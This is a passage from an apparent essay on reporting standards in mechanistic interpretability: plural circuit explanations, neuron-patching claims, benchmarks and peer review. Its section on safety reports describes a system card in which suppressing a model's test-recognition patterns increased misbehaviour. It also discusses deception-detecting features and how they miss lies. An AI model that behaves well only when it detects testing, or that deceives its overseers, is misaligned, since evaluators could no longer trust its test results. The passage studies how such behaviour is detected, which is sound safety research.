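The 53.5 percent is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16 percent of them, mostly for minor errors such as recording the wrong location. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims from the same instructions. The share with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 42 percent this time. Hedges also don't affect the coding, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Counting the 12 claims whose gap comes only from a definite article or a conventional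 verb as having no gap would lower the main figure to 47 percent.

The survey's rules also conflict with advice in the same paper. The survey puts "encodes" on the third rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the first. Someone who ran a probe and wrote "encodes" would pass the checklist but get the largest possible gap in the survey. The survey also puts "the circuit" on the third rung because it suggests uniqueness, even though Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that changing "a circuit" to "the circuit" doesn't move a claim to a different rung. So the survey is good evidence that loose causal wording is common, but it doesn't show how many authors believe they have found the only explanation.

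Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten prominent papers for a section listing the assumptions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. None had one, though six discussed some assumptions. Two coders then found no such section in a sample of 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include one. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it covered the main texts, although Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them.

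Some of the coding also seems harsh. Lin and Liu coded the 2022 paper on indirect object identification (IOI) as having no test that could have counted against its claim. But in that paper, Wang and colleagues looked for components whose removal would make their circuit and GPT-2 small behave differently, and reported finding some.

### What a pluralist report would state

If a behaviour may have several valid explanations, readers can't judge one of them without knowing which question it answers and what standard it had to meet. Here are eight things a report could state, with possible entries for the 2022 IOI circuit:

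| Item | Possible entry | Basis for the item |
|---|---|---|
| Question and contrast | Why does GPT-2 small rank "Mary" above "John", and not the reverse? | Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions |
| Intended use | Understanding how the model does the task and predicting where it fails | Méloux and colleagues |
| Level of description | Attention heads, not the features or neurons inside components | Marr's levels and the debate about decomposition |
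| Precision and its metric | 87 percent of the model's average score, measured as a difference between two logits | Joshi and colleagues for the metric |
| Interventions allowed | Mean ablation, and patching of paths between heads | Joshi and colleagues |
| Rivals searched for | A smaller circuit inside this one was about as faithful; no systematic search for a separate one | Joshi and colleagues, in part |
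| Stability | 15 sentence templates, one trained model | Joshi and colleagues |
| Left unexplained | After some removals, the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 points | Méloux and colleagues, in part |

The full list is a synthesis, since none of these researchers proposes all eight items. Joshi and colleagues come close to the first when they recommend reporting a feature's label with the examples used to establish it, but they don't ask authors to state the contrast for every explanation of behaviour. The examples matter because, if every honest text in a test set is also formal, a feature that separates honest from dishonest texts could equally well be labelled "formality". The level of description also needs its own entry, because researchers work at several levels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuits for the same behaviour can consist of whole components,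 learned features or single neurons, and that these call for different metrics.

Méloux and colleagues recommend stating the practical goals of an explanation and think that clarifying goals resolves the dispute over interpretability illusions. Clarifying goals resolves at most part of that dispute, because we can state a goal without knowing whether a given pathway is dormant.

The entry on rival explanations should describe how the authors searched for them as well as what they found. Under the Joshi checklist, authors should name the alternatives they have not ruled out, but they can name only those they have thought of. "No other circuit found" is little evidence against rivals if nobody looked, but much stronger evidence after twenty runs of a method that penalises overlap with earlier circuits.

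*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data do not exclude at a chosen level of confidence. Researchers studying circuits could list the edges that appear in every acceptable circuit and those that appear in only some. Readers could then see which parts of the explanation depend on the choice of circuit.

The last item could have helped in the dispute about networks that combine shuffles. Both accounts left out a step that Wu and colleagues later supplied, and stating each omission prominently would have shown other researchers where to look.

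### Rewriting a claim about neurons

Yavuz describes a demonstration that the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2026, using a riddle about *The Lion King*. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24 and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. One could easily summarise such a result as "these neurons are the mechanism for this answer".

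Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's neurons, but did obtain the same change of answer in smaller models by patching 12 neurons. For Qwen3-1.7B, the evidence supports a claim like this:

> Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons at the last token of the prompt with their activations from a question whose answer is "Simba" changes the model's answer to the Lion King question from "Scar" to "Simba". Replacing only four of these neurons' activations is enough to change the answer, but doing the same with 12 random neurons from the same layers does not change it. In tests on several questions, activations copied from an unrelated question often reduced the right answer's lead too, so part of the effect may not depend on "Simba". The experiment does not show that only these neurons can change the answer, or what they contribute when nobody alters them.

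Dropping "the" removes the claim of uniqueness. Some direct evidence counts against that claim. Yavuz also selected 12 neurons for their effect when set to zero, and zeroing them made the same model answer "Simba". The two groups may overlap, so this doesn't prove that two separate groups work.

"A mechanism" would still be too strong, because the model may not normally produce the answer through these neurons, even though people can change the answer through them. Yavuz calls such a result "an existence proof for *a* sufficient intervention". The rewritten claim is also limited to one model, one question and one position in the text. A broader claim would need more evidence, since the 12-neuron groups had similar effects when Yavuz reworded their questions but much weaker effects on other questions.

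Yavuz recommends that researchers report three things whenever they demonstrate the effect of a group of neurons: a control that uses activations from other questions, the number of neurons a subset needs to be sufficient, and the size of the right answer's lead before the intervention, because a small lead is easier to overturn. In Qwen3-1.7B, the control reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 85 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from 2 to 140 percent, so it is unclear how much of the patching effect is specific to the intended answer.

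Researchers who want to claim uniqueness would first have to say what counts as a rival explanation. Yavuz tested only subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, which came from 300 measured one at a time. Those 300 neurons contain about 10²¹ groups of 12. Nobody could test them all, but researchers could search for a second effective group that excludes the first 12 neurons and report what they find.

### Benchmarks that expect one circuit

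Some benchmarks for comparing circuit-finding methods use Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. A method scores well if it finds the circuit that the program is known to use. Another benchmark, MIB, rewards circuits that perform well with few parts. Chen and colleagues object that both approaches assume there is a single correct circuit.

The objection to scoring circuits by their overlap with a known answer is only partly right for Tracr. The designers know which program they put into the network, so a method that misses it has missed something real. But overlap scoring can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose the network contains two identical chains of ten edges, either of which is enough to perform the task, and the benchmark lists only the first. A method that returns the second chain scores zero, although its circuit works equally well.

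Rewarding small circuits is riskier. The three-edge IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found could score well on a benchmark that rewards small size, even though the full model probably uses the same attention head in the opposite way.

A better benchmark could include networks with two known circuits and test whether a method finds both. None of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues describe does this. Designers could still use the planted program as a reference, but they would test a circuit that differed from it with interventions instead of failing it automatically.

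*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes judging methods on five properties: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. None of these directly measures how many explanations a method misses. For example, a method that always returns the first of two identical chains is perfectly stable, even though it misses the second. A separate score for finding known alternatives would correct this omission.

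### Changes to peer review

Lin and Liu want the major machine learning conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would state whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, say what would test or count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Their example shows how authors could fill in such a form badly. For the IOI paper, they suggest listing the assumption that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test had already given evidence against this. The form would be useful only if authors could report a failed assumption without reviewers treating it as a reason to reject the paper.

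In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that review should continue after publication. They begin with the two conflicting accounts of the shuffle networks, both of which had passed peer review. They propose a public website where researchers post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished results that don't fit into papers. Much of this material already exists, scattered across forums, social media and private messages. Users would also debate guidelines and revise them as evidence came in.

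The website would track which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the website would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. For example, a claim that a certain feature is one of a model's real units assumes that the feature would also appear in another training run. Evidence that many features change with the random seed would prompt a review of that claim.

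This is a promising way to handle several explanations, because reviewers rarely know all the rival explanations when a paper first appears. Lan and colleagues admit that the website has no users yet. They also suggest using software to calculate each claim's credibility, but the results would depend on how people weighted each kind of evidence. A list of the assumptions and the experiments that bear on them would be easier to check.

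### Interpretability findings in safety reports

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Lan and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of steering used in practice. For the card, Anthropic researchers looked for activation patterns associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

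That result helps in deciding how far to trust good behaviour in tests, and using it doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. But steering shows only that changing a pattern changes behaviour. As Joshi and colleagues explain, it doesn't establish that the pattern stands for one concept, since the pattern may combine several. Suppressing a pattern could reduce both the model's suspicion that it is being tested and its general caution. Either effect would lead to more misbehaviour, but only the first would imply that the model behaves well because it recognises tests.

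Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by suppressing the same pattern in situations that don't resemble tests, and by trying other patterns that affect caution. A safety report should describe such checks because its readers need to know whether any remaining explanation would change their decision. They can ignore explanations that would not.

Reporting that something is absent from a model requires more evidence than reporting that it is present. If auditors find an active "deception" feature, they can read the relevant texts to check whether the model is deceiving anyone, so the feature is a useful clue even if its label is imprecise. If the feature stays inactive, they have no flagged texts to check. The model may be honest, or it may represent this kind of deception with features that the dictionary lacks. Lan and colleagues note that a feature can also fail to respond to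 some examples of its concept, and they recommend measuring how many it detects.

A company that cites an inactive feature as evidence of safety should report how often that feature activates on realistic examples of the behavior it is meant to detect, and whether dictionaries trained from other random seeds gave the same result. If a feature activates on 80 percent of known lies in role-playing exercises, it misses one in five of them, and it may miss a much larger share of the lies the model tells unprompted.

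### Objections to fuller reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that the choice becomes objective once researchers have fixed the question, the set of candidate explanations and the way of scoring errors. The best candidate is then the one with the lowest error, regardless of anyone's preference, although several may tie. This answers the possible worry that pluralism lets researchers defend any explanation that someone finds useful. The paper concedes, however, that people can still choose the question or the scoring to favour the explanation they already like.

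Researchers can limit this by recording their choices before they see the results. Yavuz wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and published a list of later changes. For example, Yavuz first required an effective subset to cut the right answer's lead by half, but no subset in the first experiment did so. Readers can see that Yavuz then adopted a weaker rule.

An explanation can be useful for its stated purpose without being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the properties that researchers value from those that are signs of truth. They count success on a practical task as a sign of truth, because it tests an explanation beyond the problem it was made for. But an explanation that works for steering and fails an intervention test is still a poor account of what the network does on its own. Researchers should call two explanations valid only if each passes the same demanding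 tests as a sole candidate would, not merely because neither has failed yet.

Another objection is that all this takes too much work. An exhaustive search for rival explanations is indeed impossible in a large model, but authors can easily report that they did not search. Joshi and colleagues' checklist has only seven items, and they say it isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims.

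Better controls can also be quick to run. A researcher can run a method on B cases where there should be nothing to find, such as networks with random weights, and compare those results with the real one. If the real result beats them all, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is just below 0.05 for B = 20. Yavuz compared each selected group with only one random group, so the lowest possible p-value for any one question was 0.5, although the combined evidence from many questions is much stronger. Adding 19 random groups per question would have taken little time compared with the 4,096 subsets that Yavuz measured.

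A more serious risk is that authors will fill in the forms without thinking. Lin and Liu recognise this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate. They model their proposal on econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind causal claims, but they offer no evidence that the practice has made economists' findings more reliable. Conferences could first try the requirements on a sample of submissions and see whether independent teams replicate those results more often than the rest.

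Monists, who expect a single full account, would want nearly all the same disclosures. They still need to know which part of that account a paper covers, how exact the description is, and what it omits. Researchers can therefore adopt the eight items without agreeing on whether a network has one explanation.

Pluralists and monists would still disagree about what to do when rival explanations survive testing. Suppose two circuits at the same level pass every test that anyone has proposed, but one is better for predicting errors and the other is better for editing. A pluralist could recommend each for its own use and look no further. A monist would treat both as provisional and look for an experiment that separates them or an account that contains them both.
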